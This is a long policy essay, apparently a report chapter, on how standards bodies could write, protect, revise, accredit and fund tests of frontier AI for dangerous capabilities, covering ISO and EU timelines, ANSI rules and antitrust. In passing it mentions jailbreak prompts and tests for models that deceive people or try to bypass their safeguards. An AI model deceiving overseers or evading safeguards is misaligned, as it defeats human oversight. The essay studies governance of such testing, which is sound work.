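Some test material is also dangerous to publish. In a test of whether a model helps with nerve agents, the requests may be fairly harmless, since anyone could think of them, but a good marking guide shows which instructions would work and would be useful to a terrorist. The WMDP benchmark (2024), which covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons, handles this by testing related knowledge instead, with sensitive information removed before release. This makes a public test possible, but the score measures something less than the ability to build a weapon. Prompts that get round a model's safeguards are also dangerous to publish, because anyone can use them against the model until the developer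 fixes the weakness.

The obvious compromise is to publish the requirements and the method but keep the test items secret. For the nerve-agent rule, the public document would state the 99 percent threshold and the consequence of failing, define what counts as help, explain how experts write and mark the requests, and specify the harness and the number of runs. It would also include practice examples that reveal nothing useful. The official requests and the marking guide would stay secret.

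This split also helps with the legal problem. If EU law made the standard binding, people would need free access to it, and the cigarette ruling refers to measurement methods. A public method with secret items might meet that requirement, as when a driving test has a public syllabus and unseen questions, but no court has decided this for AI. The EU's rules on access to documents let institutions refuse disclosure that would harm public security, which should cover a guide for marking answers about nerve agents. It is less clear whether they cover a harmless question that is secret only because a model could memorise it.

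Testing also gradually reveals the secret items to the developer. Suppose the body has 6,000 requests and draws 300 at random for each official test. A developer that records the requests sees 5 percent of the collection in each test. After k tests, it has seen a share of 1 − 0.95^k, which passes one half at the fourteenth test. A company that tests every update could reach that point within a year or two, so the body would need money every year for new items. The marking guide lasts longer because the assessor never has to send it to the developer.

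### Who checks the closed items

If a standards body keeps a test secret, nobody outside the body can check the questions for faults. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited, and outsiders could check the examples OpenAI published because the benchmark was public. A secret test therefore needs reviewers who didn't write the questions and don't work for a developer.

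Government specialists seem the best choice to review test items on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because they already have security clearances and some of the knowledge is classified. Anthropic, for instance, has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models on nuclear weapons knowledge. For less dangerous subjects, a panel of academics under a confidentiality agreement could review the items. The reviewers would need to check whether the items match the published method, whether the marking guide is right, whether each new set is about as hard as the last, and who has had access.

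Epoch AI, a research organisation, kept most of the problems in its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath private. Around the end of 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. A safety standard that uses private test problems should at least require the body that keeps them to publish who has seen them and who paid for them.

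Reviewers can check a random sample instead of reading every item. The 3/n rule applies to faulty items too, so if reviewers found no faults in a sample of 300, they could estimate that less than about 1 percent of all items are faulty, provided they can recognise a fault. They could then publish that figure without revealing any items.

The body can also let outsiders check some of its own conduct. Before a test, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the items, a short code calculated from the full text that would change if anyone altered a word. When it later retires and publishes the harmless items, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that these were the questions it used. Outsiders can then also look for faulty questions, though perhaps a year late. The body could never release the most dangerous items, so the public would have to rely on the government reviewers for those.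 If the government institute reviewing the items had also written them, a second institute, perhaps from an allied country, would have to review them.

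## Writing and revising standards fast enough

A standards body that keeps its test items secret has to replace them every year or two, and sometimes has to change the requirements behind them too. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, estimates that a traditional standard often takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. The report concludes that such procedures can't keep up with AI agents.

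### Where the time goes

An ISO standard on dangerous-capability testing would go through six stages. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from Norway's national standards body, Standard Norge, gives the length of each ballot, and an ISO planning sheet gives the time for the last steps.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 |
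| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | No fixed time |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 weeks, sometimes 12 or 16; optional |
| Enquiry | Translation, then a vote with comments | 8 weeks, then 12 |
| Approval | A vote on the final draft | 8 weeks; skipped by default |
| Publication | Editing, proofreading and release | About 4 months, or 5 including preparation of a final draft and the vote on it |

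ISO requires a simple majority of the committee's participating members to approve the project before it starts, and at least five of them to nominate experts. At the enquiry stage, two-thirds of those members must vote yes and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative, according to an older ISO planner.

On the default path, the project may take up to 24 months to reach the enquiry and 36 months to reach publication. ISO starts counting only after members approve the proposal, so the first ballot adds to that time. Of the 36 months, or about 156 weeks, the committee ballot takes 8 weeks, translation 8, the enquiry 12 and the final steps about 20, for a total of about 48. The other two years go to writing, negotiating and answering comments. Abolishing every ballot and translation would therefore save less than a third of the time.

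The shortest path to a standard takes nine months, because the committee goes straight from the proposal to the enquiry and skips the final vote. Translation, the enquiry ballot and publication take 36 of the 39 weeks. This path only works if the proposer arrives with a text that nearly everyone already accepts. Part 8 of ISO's AI testing series was still a working group's draft nine months after its official start.

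After publication, the usual interval before a revision is five years.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

One way to measure the gap is to compare these periods with the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length models can manage with 80 percent reliability was doubling about every four months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in the t months a standard takes.

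| Time between versions | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| 9 months | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| 18 months | 4.5 | 23 times |
| 36 months | 9 | 512 times |

Suppose a model can reliably do one-hour tasks when a committee starts work. If task length kept doubling every four months, models would manage 23-hour tasks after 18 months and 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work, after 36. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If task length doubled every eight months instead, models would manage only 23-hour tasks after 36 months.

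The measure also comes largely from software tasks, and a model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. It doesn't show how fast a particular requirement goes out of date, either. A list of test questions may be useless after two doublings, while a rule that a named executive must review test results before a release is as sensible after nine as it was before.

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, shows how quickly a test can become outdated. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models.

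The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. The first version had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43, after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems across all of FrontierMath. The corrections may explain some of the rise, but hardly most of it. If a committee had proposed a standard based on Tier 4 on the day Tier 4 launched, and finished in 18 months, it would have published the standard about four months after the test stopped being informative.

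### The European standards for high-risk AI

The European Union has the most experience of waiting for AI standards, and agreeing on what to ask for took a year. The Commission circulated a first draft of its request in May 2022, while the AI Act was still a proposal. *Standard Setting*, a history by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that the draft came back with amendments and requests for clarification. The Commission adopted the request on May 22, 2023, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it.

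In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. On June 23, 2025, the European Commission replaced its standardisation request, partly to match the final text of the AI Act. The new *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. It set a new deadline of August 31, 2025, only ten weeks later.

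JTC 21, the committee doing the work, couldn't save much time by copying international standards. The European Commission's decision allows ISO and IEC texts as a basis only if they are compatible with the Act's definitions and objectives and with the Union's values. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a standard that doesn't fit. Its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

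JTC 21 missed the August deadline too. In October 2025, its supervising boards adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the plan. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then show them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft would still go out for public enquiry, but if the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

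According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The Commission was more worried about the delay. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen that November.

The legislature then postponed the deadline for companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Companies now have until December 2, 2027, to comply for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text,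 the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026. This was six days before the duties had been due to start.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the publication of standards. If the committee is late again, companies will have to comply without its standards unless the legislature intervenes a second time.

The first finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. The vote on it closed on June 11, 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The database Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12 and that its reference in the Official Journal took effect on October 14. That was almost 41 months after the Commission first adopted its request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that the standard "changes everything",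 which is an overstatement because it covers only one of the ten subjects.

The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a company that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act. In early December 2026, EN 18286 still seemed to be the only AI standard with this status. Under the October 2025 plan, standards on risk management, accuracy, robustness and other requirements were due by the end of 2026, and the Commission must review each one before citing it. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires on February 28, 2027, so any unfinished work may need another extension.

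The first standard to arrive was process-level. That fits Roberts and Ziosi's advice to leave such standards to established bodies, though one case isn't much evidence.

### The code of practice as a faster route

Developers of general-purpose models got their detailed rules sooner, from outside the standards system. The Commission's AI Office began work on a code of practice at the end of September 2024. Independent experts chaired the drafting groups, and about a thousand participants could comment on successive drafts. The chairs delivered the final text on July 10, 2025, a little over nine months after work began. This was about ten weeks late, but three weeks before the duties the code explains began to apply.

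Much of the speed came from the procedure, which let the chairs read the comments and settle the wording themselves, without a vote by national delegations. But the code was also easier to write. Its safety chapter applies to a handful of companies, several of which had already published safety frameworks, while JTC 21 has to write requirements for everything from recruitment software to medical devices. A frontier standards body's task would be closer to writing the code.

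The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, since the Omnibus confirms that a code doesn't give a presumption of conformity. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined.

This route is attractive for a new standards body because companies can use a code while a committee turns it into a formal standard, and the committee can learn from their experience. The risk is that the code's wording becomes so familiar that nobody seriously reconsiders it.

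### Faster instruments and what they give up

ISO publishes several kinds of document that need less agreement than a full standard. One is the technical specification, such as Part 8 of the AI testing series. Pouget and Zuhdi cite another, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers AI in functions that keep machinery safe. Committee members approve a technical specification without the enquiry among all ISO members, so fewer countries have examined it.

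A publicly available specification requires still less agreement. It can record the consensus of a single working group, or of an organisation outside ISO, and a simple majority of the committee can approve it. An international workshop agreement bypasses the committee. Interested people agree on the text in an open workshop, so it may reflect the views of whoever could afford to come. ISO converts or withdraws both types after six years at most. In Europe, none of these documents can serve as a harmonised standard, which has to be a full European standard.

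NIST's "zero drafts," piloted since 2025, speed up drafting. NIST collects ideas from the public, writes as complete a text as possible, and gives it to a standards body to take through its normal procedure. Since writing and negotiation take about two-thirds of a three-year ISO project, a good zero draft could save more time than shorter ballots. But delegations that had no part in the draft may reopen every point, and if they don't, one country's agency will have decided most of the content.

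Standards bodies can also change a standard without waiting for its next scheduled revision. Under continuous maintenance, an option for ANSI-accredited bodies, anyone can propose a change at any time, and the committee must consider it by a published deadline. ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, maintains its energy standard for buildings this way, publishing individual changes as they are ready and a new edition every three years. Each change still has to satisfy the accreditation rules on comments and objections, so an urgent correction may take months.

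Living documents allow the fastest revision. HTML, the language of web pages, no longer has numbered editions, and its editors update the text whenever browser makers agree on a change. This works because HTML is a network standard in Cihon's sense, and a browser that ignored the current text would display pages badly. A developer that ignores a change to a safety standard, however, may notice no ill effects. Inspectors would also need to know which version applied, so the standards body would have to keep a dated copy of each one.

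### Which edition the law names

Even a very fast standards body may not be able to change the law quickly, because laws usually name one dated edition of a standard. The Official Journal cites EN 18286:2026, for example, and a European Commission decision on digital product passports (electronic records about a product) refers to EN 18216:2026 and other dated standards. When a committee revises a standard, the Commission has to check the new edition and publish another decision before that edition gives a presumption of conformity. For medical devices, the certification company DQS describes a June 2026 decision that introduced new and amended references for subjects from transfusion equipment to surgical implants.

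Similarly, a US regulation that incorporates a standard by reference covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved. To adopt a later edition, an agency has to amend its regulation, usually after asking for public comment.

The reference to EN 18286 took effect 94 days after the standard's adoption. If JTC 21 revised the standard every quarter and the Commission took as long each time, each edition would gain legal effect at about the time the committee replaced it.

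A legislator could refer to "the latest edition" instead. The law would update automatically, but a private committee could change companies' legal duties without any public authority reading the new text. If the committee weakened a test under pressure from its members, the law would weaken immediately. In the United States, such a reference might also be unconstitutional, since courts limit how far Congress can delegate lawmaking to private groups.

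### A slow core with fast annexes

One compromise is to split the standard into a core text and annexes. The law names the core, which rarely changes and requires developers to use the current version of the annexes. For the nerve-agent rule, the core would contain the 99 percent threshold, the ban on releasing a model that fails, and the procedure for changing an annex. The annexes would specify the test requests, the harness and the number of runs. The standards body could update the annexes every quarter, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed for tests of frontier models.

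Separating the core from the tests makes sense because they need different kinds of agreement. Fort compared three groups of countries that could write standards through their government AI institutes. She rated a small group of like-minded governments high on responsiveness and low on legitimacy, and a global group low on responsiveness and high on legitimacy. A group of like-minded governments plus China came out in the middle on both. These ratings are her own judgement, and she would leave safety thresholds to the small group. But they also suggest that a broad body could agree on the core while a smaller, expert one maintains the tests.

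Revising a technical annex can change how strict the rule is. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, so a committee could move a model across a threshold by replacing the harness, without amending the core standard.

A regulator could have 30 days to object to each new annex. To help it decide, the standards body could run the old and new tests on the same models and report which results change. The standards body should also be able to withdraw a leaked test at once. In the United States, a court might not accept annexes that the regulator had never formally adopted, so the regulator might have to approve each one itself. That would slow updates somewhat, but much less than reopening the whole standard would.

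### The case against speed

Fast procedures leave fewer chances to find mistakes. Under the European measures of October 2025, an expert could point out an error during the enquiry and still see it in the published standard. If the Commission cited that standard, companies that copied the error would benefit from the presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC promised that JTC 21 would start work on the next version immediately after publication, but a company that has just rebuilt its procedures around the first version will have reason to resist a second.

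Finding faults in a test also takes time. Epoch published its corrections to FrontierMath about eleven months after it launched Tier 4. A body that replaced its whole test every quarter would have retired the faulty items before anyone found the faults, and might have repeated the same mistakes in the next set. It could avoid this by replacing only part of the test each time and continuing to audit retired items.

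Frequent changes also make certificates go out of date. When ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, received a new edition in October 2022, certified companies had three years to adapt. Suppose instead that an AI management standard changed every quarter and each audit took six weeks. A developer would spend 24 weeks a year under audit, and preparing for auditors might become its staff's main job. Rerunning an automated test takes much less work. This is a good reason to update tests often but change requirements on the organisation rarely, except when a problem is urgent.

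A fast process favors organizations that already have a draft. Frontier developers have safety frameworks they can offer as a starting text, and staff who can answer comments within days. ITU reports that large technology companies' staff spend up to 80 hours a week on committee work, presumably counting several people together, while civil society groups and small firms lack the money and time to take part. A two-week comment period is therefore much easier for large companies to meet than for small firms and civil society groups.

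Small drafting groups add to the problem because outsiders see the text late. Others can still contribute. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Slow procedures don't guarantee openness either. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined a complaint from a group about AI standards. The group had been questioning the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21 since December 2024, ten months before the acceleration. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, called for more openness in how the standards are written.

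## Accreditation of the standards body: due process, legal standing and antitrust

In the United States, a standards body can answer complaints about secrecy or bias by getting ANSI to accredit it. ANSI checks how the body makes decisions, not whether its standards are technically sound. IACET (2026), which writes standards for professional training, calls ANSI a "process accreditor". Laboratories and auditors can also be accredited, but their accreditation shows they are competent to check compliance with a standard.

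### ANSI's rules for a committee

ANSI's Essential Requirements (2025) cover every document intended to become an American National Standard, which would include a standard on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

The committee has to be open to anyone with a direct and material interest in the subject. It can't charge fees that keep people out, reserve votes for members of a particular organisation, or set unreasonable technical qualifications. An insurer that would have to cover losses from an AI-assisted cyber-attack could ask for a seat, as could a software company that considers the project alarmist.

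The committee also has to announce the project. If someone objects within 30 days that it duplicates or conflicts with another American National Standard, including one still in preparation, the two sides must normally meet within 90 days of that deadline. They don't have to agree, but the draft can't go out for public review until they have met and reported to ANSI.

Balance requires a limit on the share of seats that any one interest category holds. ANSI's usual limit is one-third for safety standards, while for other standards a category only has to stay short of a majority. The committee must consider separate categories for producers, users and people with a general interest, and it can add others such as insurers, trade unions or regulators. Under the one-third limit, frontier developers could hold at most ten of the 30 seats. Members normally belong to the category of their employer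 or sponsor, so people worried about catastrophic risk don't get a separate category because of that concern.

ANSI separately forbids dominance, which doesn't depend on how many seats a participant holds. Even with a single vote, a developer might dominate the committee if it supplied the draft and the testing software and nobody else could understand the details. But ANSI requires no test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing.

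Each body defines consensus for itself. ANSI's example definition requires a majority of members to take part in the vote and two-thirds of those voting yes or no to approve. If all ten developers in a 30-member body oppose a draft, the other 20 members must all vote yes to pass it. If one of the 20 abstains, the draft gets 19 of 29 votes, or 65.5 percent, and fails. The one-third limit on developers' membership prevents them from passing a standard alone, but it leaves them very close to a veto.

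The committee must try to resolve every objection and tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. Unresolved objections go to all the members, who may change their votes. Any substantive change to the draft needs a new round of public comment.

Anyone harmed by a procedural decision can appeal to the standards body and then to ANSI, but must prove the harm. The body must hear a complaint that it ignored a technical argument, but need not hear an appeal about whether 99 percent is the right threshold. It has to finish its own appeals before asking ANSI for final approval, so a company that lost the vote can still delay approval by appealing.

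If nobody objects, the fixed periods total 75 days, with 30 for the announcement and 45 for public comment, the usual length for a text available online. A duplication complaint and one substantive change could raise the total to 240 days, or about eight months, before any appeal: 90 more days for the meeting, 30 for the report on it and 45 for a second comment period. The committee can continue drafting for much of this time.

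An American National Standard can't require a proprietary product or service that nobody can obtain or recreate without the owner's consent. It may require independent testing for safety reasons, but it can't name the testing facility that companies must use. A standard requiring every developer to pass MLCommons's hidden AILuminate test would probably break these rules. The committee could instead set criteria for a suitable hidden test and let a regulator choose the test.

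### The WTO's principles

For international standards, the nearest equivalent is a set of six principles that a World Trade Organization (WTO) committee adopted in 2000:

- Transparency: the body publishes its plans and drafts in time for people to comment.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can take part without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus: the procedure doesn't favour any supplier, country or region.
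- Effectiveness and relevance: standards meet regulatory and market needs and, where possible, prescribe performance instead of design.
- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating the work of other international bodies.
- Development: the body takes account of the difficulties that developing countries have in taking part.

The WTO's principles mainly address fairness between countries, while ANSI's requirements mainly address fairness between interest groups. A committee with delegates from a hundred countries who all worked for AI companies might satisfy the WTO's principle of openness, but it would fail ANSI's test of balance. The WTO principles also don't limit how many seats one interest group can hold.

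These principles matter because WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna didn't qualify as an international standard, because countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. A standard from a closed group of like-minded governments, the arrangement Fort rated as most responsive, would have the same weakness. However, the rules on technical regulations apply to goods, and it isn't clear how far they cover an AI model used over the internet.

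### What accreditation buys

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, enacted in 1996, directs federal agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards. Circular A-119 explains how to apply the Act and defines a voluntary consensus body by five attributes: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. ANSI accreditation is good evidence of all five, but the circular doesn't require it. An unaccredited AI body with equivalent procedures could therefore benefit from the preference, although it would have to persuade each agency that it qualified. An agency may also use a standard from a closed consortium, but the preference doesn't cover it.

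Only an accredited body can submit a standard for approval as an American National Standard. ANSI's Board of Standards Review mainly examines whether the body followed its procedures, though it must also reject a standard that is unfair or contrary to the public interest. It won't approve a duplicate without a compelling need. If INCITS 594, the American project on frontier AI risk, becomes an American National Standard first, a new body would have to explain why the country needs another standard on the same subject.

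A project can take a specification to ISO and IEC through the Joint Development Foundation without ANSI accreditation, as SPDX did. OpenChain, a specification for managing open-source software licences, became ISO/IEC 5230 the same way in 2020. It sets requirements for a company's internal procedures, so the route is open to process-level standards as well as technical formats.

A project that only frontier developers joined would lack balance. It might obtain an ISO number and still not count as a voluntary consensus body in the United States, and that status also affects its position under antitrust law.

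### Whom antitrust law protects

A standards committee brings competitors together to decide what they may sell. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms.

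Companies have used safety standards against competitors before. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the National Electrical Code and vote at its annual meeting against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies hadn't broken the association's rules, but in 1988 the Supreme Court held that they weren't immune from antitrust liability.

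O'Keefe and colleagues argued that genuine standard-setting is a less risky way for AI laboratories to work together on safety because antitrust law gives it special protection, citing 15 U.S.C. § 4302. That section is part of a 1984 law on joint research, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (sections 4301 to 4306), which Congress extended to standards bodies in 2004.

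The Act gives a standards body two main protections when it writes, revises or interprets a voluntary consensus standard, or uses one to check compliance. Courts must apply the rule of reason. And if the body notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work, a successful claimant can recover only actual damages instead of the usual three times that amount. To qualify, the body must have the five attributes listed in Circular A-119. Here too, accreditation is useful evidence but is not required.

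O'Keefe and colleagues' claim is only partly right, because the Act explicitly excludes participating companies from its definition of a standards body. Suppose a committee unlawfully shuts out a small AI company, which loses $100 million as a result. The body would owe at most $100 million if it had filed its notice, but a developer that took part in the scheme could still owe $300 million.

Companies can get similar protection for themselves by forming a joint research venture. For example, several developers could build a test for biological risk together and notify the agencies. But the protection doesn't cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, unless the restriction is needed to stop them misusing one another's confidential information.

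| Conduct | Standards body | Companies taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or revising a voluntary consensus standard | Rule of reason; actual damages if it gave notice | No special protection |
| Building a test in a joint research venture | Protected only if it is a partner | Rule of reason; actual damages if they gave notice |
| Fixing prices or dividing markets | Not protected | Not protected |
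| Agreeing to slow the companies' separate research | Not protected | Not protected |

Companies still benefit indirectly from a fair committee. In the conduit case, the Supreme Court acknowledged that safety standards can help competition when experts decide on the merits and the procedure keeps commercial interests from biasing the result. A company that worked through a balanced committee, which gave written reasons and allowed appeals, would be much easier to defend than one that had settled the same text privately with two rivals.

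### The waiver dispute

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of more capable models. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he also asked for legal permission to coordinate, writing that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He was concerned that regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones cooperate.

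Other companies were divided. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver.

They were discussing different kinds of cooperation. Telling a rival about a newly discovered jailbreak resembles sharing information on computer viruses, which the antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise concerns. Amodei's plan also included common safety standards and limits on development. As Holland & Knight describes it, companies might agree that a model with a given capability must pass certain alignment checks before they develop it further or release it, and might also limit the computing power they use for training. A court could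 treat such limits as restricting output.

Good intentions may do little to protect a standards body from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids led to dangerous work, but the Court would not accept an argument that competition itself was unsafe.

A standards body could make some coordination easier to defend under antitrust law. It could write the rule that a model which fails the nerve-agent test must not be sold, and each company could decide for itself whether to follow it. If developers instead promised one another to hold back their models until next summer, calling the promise a standard would hardly protect them. It is less clear how a court would treat a mutual promise to follow the body's rule. It would be safest for the government to make the rule binding, because companies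 that obey a federal regulation don't need an agreement with their competitors. Companies can generally lobby together for such a regulation.

Officials have mostly preferred guidance to an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Justice Department was considering updated guidance and that its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's Antitrust Division, said that genuine safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Guidance would also fill a gap, because the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including their safe harbours for joint research (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026).

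Congress had considered an antitrust exemption for AI companies before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. By October the companies seemed to be asking for more. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, described them approaching Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

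The matter still seemed unresolved on November 17, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation might deal with the safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries, including steel, have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

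A new AI standards body could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the body's plan. The letter wouldn't prevent a competitor or a state from suing, but the body would learn of any serious objection the department had before its first meeting.

### Joining, applying later or staying outside

People who want safety standards for advanced AI can join an accredited body, found their own and apply for it to be accredited later, or work without accreditation.

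Joining an accredited body is the quickest way to gain legal standing. INCITS is accredited and has a project on frontier AI, which the director of the Frontier Model Forum has publicly supported. But new members would have to accept INCITS's procedures and persuade people who don't share their aims. If they held ten of 30 seats, they would need ten more votes to pass anything. Under ANSI's rules, they could not exclude members who think the risks are exaggerated.

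This is a real cost, and *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) acknowledges that accountability often comes at the expense of speed. But a committee whose members already agree won't test a standard well. Sceptics may notice that a requirement is useless or impossible to check, and an agency that adopts the standard will eventually have to answer their objections anyway. The larger danger is that the committee will weaken every demanding requirement until the developers no longer use their ten votes to block agreement.

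A new body that applies for accreditation later can choose its own subject and publish its standards for free from the start. To become accredited, it must be a legal entity and submit its written procedures, which ANSI opens to public comment before a council decides on the application. Afterwards it must accept audits and file compliance forms. ANSI (2026) warned that missing that year's March deadline could put a body's accreditation at risk. If ANSI withdraws accreditation, the body's American National Standards lose that status.

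The founders should adopt balanced procedures at the first meeting, even if they don't apply for accreditation for years. Suppose developers start with 15 of 30 seats because they are paying for the work. To meet the one-third limit later, the body would have to give five of their seats to others or expand the committee to 45. The developers could resist either change and might threaten to leave. Adopting balanced procedures early also lets the body claim the federal preference and the antitrust protection before ANSI has examined it.

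Forgoing accreditation makes sense for a small group of independent experts who write and replace tests. If none of them works for a developer, their meetings raise few antitrust problems, and they can correct a faulty test without a ballot. An agency could still use their work, but it would have less assurance that objectors had been heard.

ANSI's rules apply only to American National Standards, so an accredited body can issue other documents under faster procedures. It could put the core requirements through the full process and let independent experts maintain the tests. The tests wouldn't be American National Standards, and a regulator would have to decide which of them to accept. But the body would reserve the full process for questions such as who must test and what happens after a failure, where people who disagree have the strongest claim to a hearing.

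Of these arrangements, founding a body with balanced procedures and applying for accreditation later seems best if the founders have several years and independent funding. If legislators are likely to choose a text sooner, joining INCITS is the better choice, because a modest standard that already exists is much more likely to become law than a stricter one from a body that is still recruiting members.

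## Who controls and funds the body

Frontier developers have the most money to give a new standards body, and the most prominent proposal of 2026 would take most of the budget from them. On July 14, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for an American standards body under federal oversight. The body would test the models of Google DeepMind, which he runs. He wants it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded mainly by their fees.

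### Hassabis's proposal

The body would first choose benchmarks to decide which models to test. Any model that scored above the body's thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not the public could download its weights. Less capable models, for instance from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

Developers would submit a frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in cyber-attacks and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would advise on the first tests, but the body would eventually write held-out tests without their help.

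Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the body had shown that its assessment worked, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the assessment works, or by when. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory system. Without one, companies could keep asking for another year of trials.

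The proposal won support from people who rarely agree. According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation. Some of this support may depend on the parts Hassabis left open.

### From a White House order to a private plan

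The administration already had its own voluntary review. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reported that Trump signed an order on June 2 asking developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier version had a 90-day window. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had persuaded the White House to drop that version in May. The June order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, so the compulsory test at the end of Hassabis's plan would have been a real change.

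That change looked possible for a few weeks. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a FINRA-style body, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the planned organisation as a public-private body that would supervise the release of AI models.

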